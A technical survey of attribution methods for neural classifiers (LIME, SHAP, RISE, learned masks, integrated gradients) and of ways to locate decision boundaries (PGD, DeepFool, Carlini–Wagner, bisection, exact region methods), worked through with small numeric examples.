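LIME can reveal when a classifier makes correct predictions from irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, LIME assigned high importance to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

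Whether g describes the decision boundary depends on where the samples fall. LIME can also use the predicted label, 1 or 0, in place of the probability. If all the samples have the same label, the best fit is a constant and every coefficient is zero. In the two-feature model, this happens if the samples don't include (0, 0). With all four inputs and equal weights, each feature gets a coefficient of 1/2. Probabilities vary within a class, so they give non-zero coefficients even when all the samples are on one side of the boundary. But those coefficients describe changes within the class, and the line where g predicts a tie is an extrapolation.

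### Surrogates fitted at the boundary

Even when samples fall on both sides of the boundary, they may be too spread out to show its nearest part. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on a random forest that separated two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. For three widely separated inputs, LIME's fitted boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each one. For tabular data, LIME draws samples from a distribution fitted to the whole data set and uses distance to the input only to weight them. Features that matter across the whole data set can therefore hide those that matter near the input.

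Laugel and colleagues' alternative, Local Surrogate, first finds a nearby input of the other class by sampling in spheres of growing radius around the original. It then samples evenly in a ball around that point, labels the samples with the classifier, and fits a linear model to them. They measured how well each surrogate reproduced the classifier's labels near the original input, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a credit data set, the average was 0.67 for LIME, 0.70 for LIME with a kernel width tuned to the data, and 0.85 for Local Surrogate. On the half-moons, the averages were 0.89, 0.96 and 0.97, so LIME with a tuned width nearly matched Local Surrogate, but tuning helped little on the four real data sets.

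Filling a ball with samples becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) searches along lines instead. The method takes the k nearest training examples of the opposite class and draws a line from the input to each. It repeatedly halves each line, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, until it locates a boundary point. Around the closest such point, it generates samples by raising and lowering the features, and fits a logistic regression to their labels. The attribution is the regression's coefficient vector, which is perpendicular to the fitted boundary and so estimates the normal to the model's decision boundary.

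The number of evaluations hardly depends on the number of features, but it can be large. With 1,000 lines, as in the main image experiments, and 20 halvings per line, the search takes 20,000 evaluations. The method then labels 500 samples for each sampling radius it tests.

For images, the search runs in the codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, because distances between codes reflect content better than distances between pixel values. The coefficients refer to attributes people have annotated, such as "smiling", so the result is not a pixel heatmap.

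To test the method against a known answer, Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated images of flowers whose class depended on two flat boundaries in parameters such as petal length. The network they trained labelled 98.75% of test images correctly, so its boundaries had to be close to the true ones. Over 50 images, the average cosine similarity between the coefficients and the better-matching true boundary was 0.925, against 0.719 for a version of LIME that used the same attributes. (Parallel vectors have a cosine similarity of 1.)

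The boundary was also closer along their direction, at a distance of 0.6 instead of 1.0. This is weaker evidence, because the method sets its sampling radius to make that distance small. On photographs of celebrities, the two distances were almost the same, 2.0 and 2.1.

The choice of method can reverse the sign of an attribution. For one patient in a heart-disease data set, the boundary method gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence on the prediction of disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider both results possible, since the boundary method describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes probabilities around the patient.

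*Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that shows people the boundary without fitting a surrogate. An autoencoder generates variations of a misclassified image, the classifier labels each one, and the system colours the images by label so that users can see where the label changes. Users can also follow a sequence of images that morphs across the boundary. In one example, the size of the loop and the straightness of the line changed as a handwritten 4 became a 9. Users have to name such features themselves, and the system gives no scores. Zeng and colleagues support it with case studies, not a controlled test of whether users understand the classifier better.

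### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For attribution, the members are the d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect when the features arrive one at a time in random order, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) explains.

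Averaging over orderings solves occlusion's problem with the two-feature model. If v is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, the feature added first changes the class from B to A and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so both Shapley values are 1/2, whereas removing one feature at a time gave zero for both. An exact calculation for d features requires 2ᵈ values of v, or about 10¹⁵ for an image with 50 superpixels.

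Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression also produces Shapley values. The regression is like LIME's, but without a limit on the number of features, and it gives a set of k present features the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the fit to match the model exactly in those two cases and makes the attributions complete.

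This method, KernelSHAP, estimates the regression from a sample of sets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reports that it was much more accurate than averaging over sampled orderings for two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as a linear approximation of the model over randomly masked inputs, with masks drawn in proportion to these weights.

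LIME gives samples less weight the farther they are from the original input, but KernelSHAP gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly complete ones. If the empty input belongs to another class, the regression always includes samples from both sides of a decision boundary. However, the samples may cross that boundary far from the original input, so the coefficients may not resemble the normal to the nearest piece of the boundary.

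### Marginal and conditional absence

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the framework that includes KernelSHAP, treats an absent feature as unknown and averages the model's output over its possible values. There are two common ways to do this. The marginal value function takes the absent features' values from reference data, regardless of the features that are present:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the reference data

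The conditional value function averages only over data that match the present features:

v(S) = average of f(X) over data with X_S = x_S

Either average multiplies the number of model evaluations, so 1,000 sets with 100 reference examples require 100,000 evaluations. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average, but because it is hard to estimate, they approximate it with the marginal average by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two averages generally differ when features depend on each other.

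Suppose a model outputs f(x) = x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data, and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the marginal and conditional value functions are both 1/2 with no features present and 1 with both present. With only x₂ present, the marginal value is still 1/2, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional value is 1, because x₂ reveals x₁, so the Shapley values are 1/4 for each feature.

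If the class changes at x₁ = 1/2, the boundary normal is (1, 0). The marginal attribution is parallel to this normal, and the conditional attribution is at 45 degrees to it. But the marginal calculation evaluates the model at inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data and on which a trained network can behave arbitrarily. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it to measure the information that features carry. The marginal version is more suitable for finding which features can change the model's answer, provided that the model's outputs on unusual inputs are meaningful.

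### Random masks and learned masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. With N masks M₁, …, M_N, the estimate for pixel p is

R(p) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

where E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random amount. An absent pixel is one that the mask has dimmed to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. In a photograph of sheep that a network also labelled "cow", RISE traced the "cow" prediction to a black sheep.

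RISE ranks pixels but does not divide the score among them. In the two-feature model, with scores in place of probabilities, the first feature gets (15 + 7)/2 = 11 and the second gets (15 + 3)/2 = 9. A third feature that the model ignored would get 5, the average of all four scores. The masks hide about half of the image on average, so most samples are far from the original, regardless of where the nearest decision boundary is.

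Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replace random masks with one that gradient descent learns for each image. The mask m(p) is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it goes. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class probability f fall sharply, by minimising

λ Σₚ (1 − m(p)) + f(x after applying m)

where λ sets the price of deleting pixels. A "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the probability high. Absent can mean an average colour, random noise or a strong blur. Fong and Vedaldi used about 300 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass.

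A later method fixes the mask's area instead of penalizing it, then finds the smallest area that reaches a chosen output (*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, 2019). Training a second network to predict masks reduces the computation to one forward pass per image (*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2018). The mask network in *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) produces a mask for every class in one pass, but each classifier needs its own trained mask network.

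Learning a deletion mask explores a decision boundary whenever the mask changes the predicted class. Like a search for adversarial examples, it can lower the network's confidence without removing the object. One mask did this by adding swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole that the network was supposed to recognise in place.

Fong and Vedaldi made such solutions harder to find by learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting it slightly at random. They also preferred blurring parts of the image to replacing them with a constant colour or noise, which more easily creates sharp edges. These measures restrict the search to smoother changes, so the mask depends on the measures as well as on the classifier's boundary.

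### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two scores for testing a heatmap. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is better because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred image and restores its pixels in the same order. Here a high score is better.

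A four-pixel image is enough to show how the scores work. Let pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the class probability be

p = 0.4x₁ + 0.3(1 − x₂) + 0.2x₃

The model's output does not depend on the fourth pixel. For the image (1, 0, 1, 0), p is 0.9, partly because the second pixel is black. One heatmap ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. A blur that averages all four pixels makes each one grey (0.5).

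| Test | Order | Probability after 0 to 4 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, replacing with black | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.475 |
| Deletion, replacing with black | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.425 |
| Deletion, replacing with grey | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.594 |
| Deletion, replacing with grey | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.606 |
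| Insertion into the blurred image | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.756 |
| Insertion into the blurred image | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.744 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the five points, so the first is (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3/2)/4 = 0.475. With black as the replacement, the second heatmap scores better, because replacing a pixel that is already black changes nothing. With grey, the first heatmap scores better on both tests. In a model that only adds up the pixels' effects, the best order ranks pixels by the drop each causes under the chosen replacement. The scores therefore favour attributions based on the same definition of absence as the test.

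On ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer network, Petsiuk and colleagues report the best deletion score for RISE, at 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding square. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero, as RISE does, which may have helped RISE. But RISE also had the best score on their insertion test, which uses blur, with 0.727 against 0.694 for LIME.

Partly deleted images also differ from the training images, so the probability can change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline. They start the insertion test from a blurred image to avoid such edges. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They therefore replace deleted pixels with a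 constant value, even though this creates edges. A heatmap can then get a good deletion score by highlighting pixels whose removal creates a misleading pattern, much like the mask that drew swirls on the cup.

Neither score measures when the input crosses the decision boundary. If the four-pixel model has two classes, the boundary is at p = 0.5. When pixels are replaced with grey, the input crosses the boundary at the third replacement in both orders, but the deletion scores differ.

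## How a decision boundary is located

The goal of a boundary search is usually to find the boundary point nearest the input, because moving the input there is the smallest change that alters the decision. A single formula gives this point for a linear model, but finding it exactly is usually impractical for a deep network. Most searches therefore look for a nearby crossing, without a guarantee that it is the nearest.

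### Why the nearest point is hard to find

Wang and colleagues point out that finding the nearest piece of boundary is equivalent to certifying local robustness. To certify robustness within a distance r of an input, a program must prove that no input closer than r gets a different label from the original. Anyone who knows the nearest boundary point can check this by comparing its distance with r. Conversely, a program that can test any r can find the distance to the boundary by trying larger and smaller values. Certification is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks.

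The difficulty comes from the linear regions. Suppose a network with two features and two classes has the margin

M(x) = 3 − x₁ − 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 1)

At the input (0, 0), the margin is 3 and the ReLU is off, so the gradient is (−1, 0) and only x₁ seems to matter. Increasing x₁ alone leads to the boundary at (3, 0), a distance of 3. But when x₂ exceeds 1, the ReLU switches on and the margin becomes 6 − x₁ − 3x₂. The boundary in that region is the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 6, and its nearest point to the input is (0.6, 1.8), about 1.90 away. This part of the boundary is closer, but it does not affect the gradient at the input.

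A program can check every region when there are only two, but a deep network can have far too many to check, so practical searches follow gradients or compare labels.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes how far each feature may move and looks for the worst input within that limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule, which in simplified notation is

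x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇J(x)))

Here J is the training loss for the original class, which rises as the network gives that class a lower probability. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to a distance of ε. The older fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε.

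In the example, with ε = 1.6, PGD from (0, 0) moves only x₁. It stops at (1.6, 0), where the margin is still 1.4, without reaching the boundary. Starting from a random point within the limits can avoid this. About 19% of starts have x₂ above 1, and from there PGD reaches (1.6, 1.6), where the margin is −0.4 and the class has changed.

Restarts may matter less in real networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that gradient searches from 100,000 random points around each example ended with similar losses. This suggests that a few starts are enough to find most of what gradient search can find, though there may be inputs with higher loss that it rarely reaches.

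PGD maximises the loss instead of minimising the distance, so it often continues well past the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore considered it unsuitable for measuring distances (*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, 2020).

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly treats the network as linear. At the current point it computes, for every rival class k,

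- the gap gₖ, which is the original class's score minus the rival's score
- the vector wₖ, which is the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the original class's score.

If the network were linear, the boundary with class k would be at a distance of gₖ/‖wₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and steps to its predicted boundary:

x ← x + (gₖ/‖wₖ‖²) wₖ

DeepFool then recomputes the score gaps and gradients and repeats the step until the label changes. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the total displacement by 2%.

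DeepFool is greedy and may miss the nearest point. In the example it goes straight to (3, 0) and, with the extra 2%, returns (3.06, 0). On real networks it found much shorter displacements across the boundary than the fast gradient sign method did. For CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average displacement was 0.27% of the image's length as a vector, compared with 3.5% for the fast gradient sign method. Part of this difference arises because the fast gradient sign method limits the largest change to any pixel rather than the length of the whole displacement. On a network for small photographs, DeepFool found slightly shorter displacements than the optimisation used by Szegedy and colleagues, and took about 1 second per image instead of more than 50.

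### Carlini–Wagner

The Carlini–Wagner search, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), builds the distance into the quantity it minimises. The original problem is to find the smallest displacement δ that gives x + δ a chosen label t. Standard optimisers handle that condition badly, so the search replaces it with a penalty. For straight-line distance, *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives an objective of this form:

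minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(G(x + δ), −κ)

G is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, so it is positive until the network predicts t. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero at the boundary, so moving further into class t does not reduce it. A larger κ places the result deeper in class t.

The constant c sets the trade-off between staying close to the input and changing the label. If c is too small, staying close outweighs changing the label. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that the search finds a suitable c by repeated halving, so each result requires several optimisations.

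In the example, G is the margin M. With c = 2 and κ = 0, the nearest boundary point (0.6, 1.8) has the lowest cost, 3.6. But gradient descent from (0, 0) gets stuck at (1, 0), where the cost is 5, because the ReLU is off and increasing x₂ does not seem to lower the cost. If it starts with x₂ above 1, gradient descent reaches the nearest boundary point.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that more complex searches such as this one generally find displacements very similar to DeepFool's, but take more computation and tuning. Wang and colleagues instead ran Carlini–Wagner, PGD and AutoPGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, and kept the closest crossing. Running several attacks can tighten the upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but it cannot prove that no closer crossing exists.

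### Bisection

Bisection, which Vlassopoulos and colleagues also use, starts with a line segment between two inputs that the network classifies differently. It repeatedly halves the segment and keeps the half whose ends have different predicted labels. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original length. The search needs only the predicted labels, so it also works when gradients are zero or unavailable.

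Suppose the second input in the example is (4, 2), where the margin is −4. The midpoint, (2, 1), has a margin of 1, so the search keeps the half between (2, 1) and (4, 2). It converges on the boundary point (2.4, 1.2), which is 2.68 from the first input. The position of this point depends on the choice of the second input. If the line between the inputs crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings.

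A line between two classes may pass through a third. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) bisected lines between random pairs of training images and stopped if a midpoint belonged to a third class. The search succeeded for 79% of pairs of ones and twos in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, but for only 12% of pairs of automobiles and birds in a 21-million-parameter network trained on small photographs. A search for any boundary could have continued, because a midpoint in a third class still differs in class from both endpoints.

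Their alternative, DeepDIG, moves the two ends closer together before bisecting:

1. An autoencoder learns to change images of the first class as little as possible while making the classifier assign them to the second.
2. Another autoencoder learns to change the results slightly so that the classifier assigns them to the first class again.
3. Bisection between the outputs of the two autoencoders continues until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

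This raised the success rates to 99% for the digits and 71% for the photographs. Karimi and colleagues, judging by eye, also found that the points looked more like real images, although the automobiles and birds lost their colours. By contrast, bisecting random pairs of clothing images produced blends of trousers and pullovers.

### What the searches return

The table gives each search's result for the example with input (0, 0), which is deliberately misleading for gradients.

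| Search | What it returns | Point in the example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, from a start with x₂ above 1 | a point within a fixed limit, often well past the boundary | (1.6, 1.6) | 2.26 |
| DeepFool | a point just past the boundary, usually near the input | (3.06, 0) | 3.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner, from a start with x₂ above 1 | a point at the boundary, usually near the input | (0.6, 1.8) | 1.90 |
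| Bisection towards (4, 2) | a boundary point on a chosen line, possibly far from the input | (2.4, 1.2) | 2.68 |

The choice affects any attribution built on the search. The boundary normal at DeepFool's crossing is parallel to (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight, while the normal at the nearest point is parallel to (1, 3).

All of these searches can also return the sequence of points they visit. Zeng and colleagues create their morphing sequences by taking equal steps between the compressed codes of two images. PGD and DeepFool follow the network's gradients instead, so their intermediate points may not look like natural variations of the image.

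An untargeted search accepts any change of label, while a targeted search continues until the model gives a chosen label. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that DeepFool is untargeted. PGD can do either. To reach a target, it lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the original one. A targeted search is better for explaining why a model labels a photograph "beagle" and not "foxhound". But the search may pass through other classes on the way, and then it enters the foxhound region at a point that does not border the beagle region.

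An untargeted search can be done by running a targeted search for every class and keeping the closest result. This is often more accurate than a direct untargeted search, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore uses a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to estimate which targets are easiest and hardest to reach.

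### Exact methods

Exact methods become practical when the network is small or the search covers only part of the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, which finds every linear region along a line between two inputs. They illustrate it with a loan model that takes a person's age a and income b, in thousands of dollars, and has two ReLU units with the inputs

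−1.7a + b + 3 and 2a − 1.3b + 3

As the person goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, the first unit's input rises from −1 to 2 and the second's falls from 4 to −2. The first input crosses zero a third of the way along the line and the second crosses it two thirds of the way along, so the line divides into three pieces, and the network is linear on each. In a deeper network, ExactLine treats each piece as a new line for the next layer and divides it in the same way. Every class score is linear within each final piece, so algebra gives the exact points where two scores tie.

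Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Along one line of positions for an approaching aircraft, they found a stretch where the advice was "strong left" between positions where it was "weak left". Checking separate points along the same line had missed this stretch.

ExactLine can also compute integrated gradients (IG) exactly. It multiplies each piece's constant gradient by the change in the features across that piece and adds up the results. Sotoudeh and Thakur used these exact values to measure the error of the usual approximation on three networks for small photographs, with as many sample points as the completeness check required. The average errors were 24%, 25% and 45%. The completeness check can miss such errors because it tests only the total, in which errors in different pixels can cancel out.

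Getting within 5% of the exact attributions took an average of 137 to 269 evenly spaced gradients, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Averaging the gradients at both ends of each interval reduced this to between 92 and 223, although it was less accurate for some images. The exact calculation needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients, so Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using it on test images to decide how many sample points to take.

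They also found that, on small photographs, lines from images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method typically crossed 1.78 times as many linear regions as random lines of the same length. Averaged over the images, the gradients along these lines differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250%. A search that uses only the first gradient can therefore go far in the wrong direction, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient after every step.

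*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact approach to a flat two-dimensional slice of input space. Each unit in the first layer cuts the slice along a straight line. The first layer is linear within each resulting piece, so the next layer's units cut that piece along straight lines too. After the last layer, SplineCam draws the line where the scores tie inside each piece, and these segments form the whole boundary within the slice. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the boundary as a single flat surface from the final layer, folded by the earlier layers.

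SplineCam takes about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced its max-pooling layers with average pooling for simplicity, so their figures are for a modified version. They also used SplineCam to track a network's decision boundary as it learned to distinguish two kinds of cat. The boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), changed suddenly by epoch 150, and was almost still from epoch 200 on. In one slice, it moved out of view.

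A slice through three images contains only weighted mixtures of those images, so the nearest boundary point almost always lies outside it. Geometric projection searches the full input space. Wang and colleagues cite work by Fromherz and colleagues and by Jordan and colleagues for this method. It starts in the input's linear region, computes the distances to the region's walls and to any boundary piece inside it, and explores neighbouring regions in order of distance. The search can stop once every unexplored region is farther away than the closest boundary point found so far. In the earlier example, the search would cross the wall at x₂ = 1 and find (0.6, 1.8). With many features and units, there can be too many regions to explore.

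### What searches have found about real boundaries

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used DeepFool to measure how far images are from the boundary in different directions. They first generated points with 100 features, where the classes differed along one direction and the other 99 held random noise. A network with ten hidden layers labelled all the test points correctly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the direction that separated the classes, 12.4 when DeepFool could use any combination of the other 99 directions, and 102 when it could use only three of them. The boundary therefore lay across the useful direction, and the network barely responded to changes in the others.

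For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine texture. In networks for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the distances were more similar across frequencies.

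This pattern could have come from the networks' design rather than the images. To test this, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For the digits and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies, so the images determined most of the pattern. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the resulting network was insensitive to changes in those frequencies. These experiments are good evidence that a boundary lies close to an image mainly in directions that help to separate the training classes. But a frequency pattern covers the whole image, so the experiments do not show which individual pixels matter.

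Karimi and colleagues measured how much boundaries twist. They drew lines between pairs of DeepDIG's boundary points and counted how often the predicted label changed between neighbouring samples on each line. On handwritten digits, the label changed at 3.7% of steps for a convolutional network and 1.8% for a fully connected one, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The figures for images of clothing were 3.5% and 1.7%. The convolutional networks had more twisted boundaries even though they had a third as many parameters, and their test accuracy was slightly higher. This comparison covers only one network of each kind and one pair of classes per data set.

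In March 2026, Burfitt and colleagues tested whether networks with smaller decision boundaries generalise better. They estimated each boundary's volume, meaning its size as a surface, like the length of a curve in two dimensions. To do this, they chose 100,000 random points in a region and calculated the share within a tiny distance ε of the boundary. For small ε, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's volume. They checked each point with the fast gradient sign method, which can miss a crossing, so the result tends to be an underestimate.

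One study measured the decision boundary in two regions, one around the training images and one around boundary points found by bisecting lines between images of different classes. The researchers trained sets of ten networks on each of three image collections at several rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. In convolutional networks, the boundary around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. But the boundary between the classes generally grew as dropout increased.

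The results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On handwritten digits, more dropout reduced the boundary between the classes with one training algorithm and enlarged it with another. Burfitt and colleagues report that boundary volume was inversely related to accuracy in their convolutional networks, but this fits only the measurements around the training images.

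## How the boundary's shape changes which features are credited

In a two-class linear model, the gradient of the score is normal to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad and the average gradient inside IG therefore both give this normal, up to scale, for every input.

In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input may not be normal to the nearby boundary, because each linear region has its own gradient and the boundary consists of many flat pieces with different normals. The gradient may instead be normal to a distant piece, or to no piece of the boundary.

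### Which piece the gradient describes

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) describes the gradient as perpendicular either to a piece of the boundary in the input's own linear region or, if that region contains none, to an extension of a nearby boundary. But that extension may not line up with any real piece of the boundary, because a region can have a linear formula unique to it.

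*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that encounters such extensions when checking whether any input within a fixed distance of a given input has a different label. When the algorithm finds a possible boundary piece, it moves the input to the closest point on the piece's infinite extension. If the label there is unchanged, the point lies outside the region where the formula holds, and the algorithm cannot tell whether a real crossing is within range. On four small networks for handwritten digits, the basic version could not decide for this reason on 7, 8, 16 and 9 of 100 test images. The algorithm also examines neighbouring regions, so these figures do not measure how often the gradient at the input itself is misleading.

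Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient at an input often fails to describe the nearest piece of the decision boundary, because attacks that recompute the gradient at every step usually outperform the fast gradient sign method, which computes it once. If the first gradient already described that piece, the extra steps would gain little.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* tests a single input by comparing the local formula's predicted distance to the boundary with the distance to the edge of the linear region. If the predicted boundary is no farther away than the edge, it is the true nearest boundary, since any crossing outside the region would be at least as far away. If the edge is closer, the test guarantees only that the label stays the same up to the edge. Ordinary training tends to produce small regions, so this guarantee is usually weak.

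### A boundary with one corner

A model with two features and one corner is enough to separate the gradient from the nearest boundary. Let the margin of class A over class B be

m(x₁, x₂) = min(2x₁, x₂ + 1)

A negative value means the model predicts B. A network with one ReLU can compute this function as 2x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The function has two linear regions, which meet along the line 2x₁ = x₂ + 1. The decision boundary has two straight pieces, along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, which meet at a right angle at (0, −1).

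At the input (1, 0.5), the two formulas give 2 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 and the gradient is (0, 1), which makes it seem that only x₂ matters. Following the gradient downhill lowers x₂ until the input reaches the boundary at (1, −1), a distance of 1.5. Lowering x₁ instead reaches the boundary at (0, 0.5), a distance of only 1. The normal there is (1, 0), so the nearest part of the boundary credits x₁ rather than x₂.

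The test detects the problem because the edge of the linear region is only 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22 from the input, while the predicted boundary is 1.5 away. But at (3, 0), the predicted boundary is 1 away and the edge is about 2.24 away, so the gradient describes the nearest piece of the boundary.

The mismatch occurs because the two formulas have different slopes. The gradient comes from the formula with the smaller value, but the nearest piece of the boundary belongs to the formula with the smaller ratio of value to slope. Here one formula has value 1.5 and slope 1, and the other has value 2 and slope 2. The first supplies the gradient because 1.5 is less than 2, but the second supplies the nearest piece because 2/2 is less than 1.5/1. The same mismatch occurs for every class A input between the lines 2x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₁ = x₂ + 1. These inputs fill a wedge of about 18 degrees, or about a fifth of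 the 90-degree corner that class A occupies.

Replacing 2x₁ with 10x₁ would leave the boundary and every prediction unchanged, but the wedge would grow to about 44% of the corner. If both slopes were 1, the wedge would disappear. The gradient therefore depends on how steeply the margin rises on each side of the corner, as well as on the boundary's shape.

### Credit from different boundary points

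IG can give either feature all the credit for the same input, depending on which boundary point serves as the baseline. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact calculation, which adds up the credit from each linear region, gives these results:

- **From (0, 0.5), the nearest boundary point:** Only x₁ changes. The margin rises at a rate of 2 until x₁ reaches 0.75, then stays at 1.5. The attributions are (1.5, 0).
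- **From (0, 0):** The path enters the second region at (0.67, 0.33). Up to there, x₁ earns 2 × 0.67 = 1.33. After that, x₂ earns its remaining change of 0.17. The attributions are (1.33, 0.17).
- **From (1, −1), the point that the gradient leads to:** Only x₂ changes, and the path stays in one region. The attributions are (0, 1.5).

All three baselines are on the boundary, so each set of attributions adds up to the margin of 1.5. Completeness holds for all three sets, so it cannot show which set is most relevant to the decision.

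Even baselines on the same flat piece can give opposite results. As the baseline moves along x₁ = 0 from (0, 0.5) down to the corner, the normal stays at (1, 0), but the credit shifts from x₁ to x₂. With the baseline at (0, −0.7), each feature gets 0.75. From the corner, the path never enters the region where x₁ affects the margin, so x₂ gets all 1.5. Choosing a baseline on the right piece of the boundary therefore doesn't guarantee that IG's attributions will match that piece's normal. This matters for methods such as BIG and AGI, which search for a boundary point and may return different ones.

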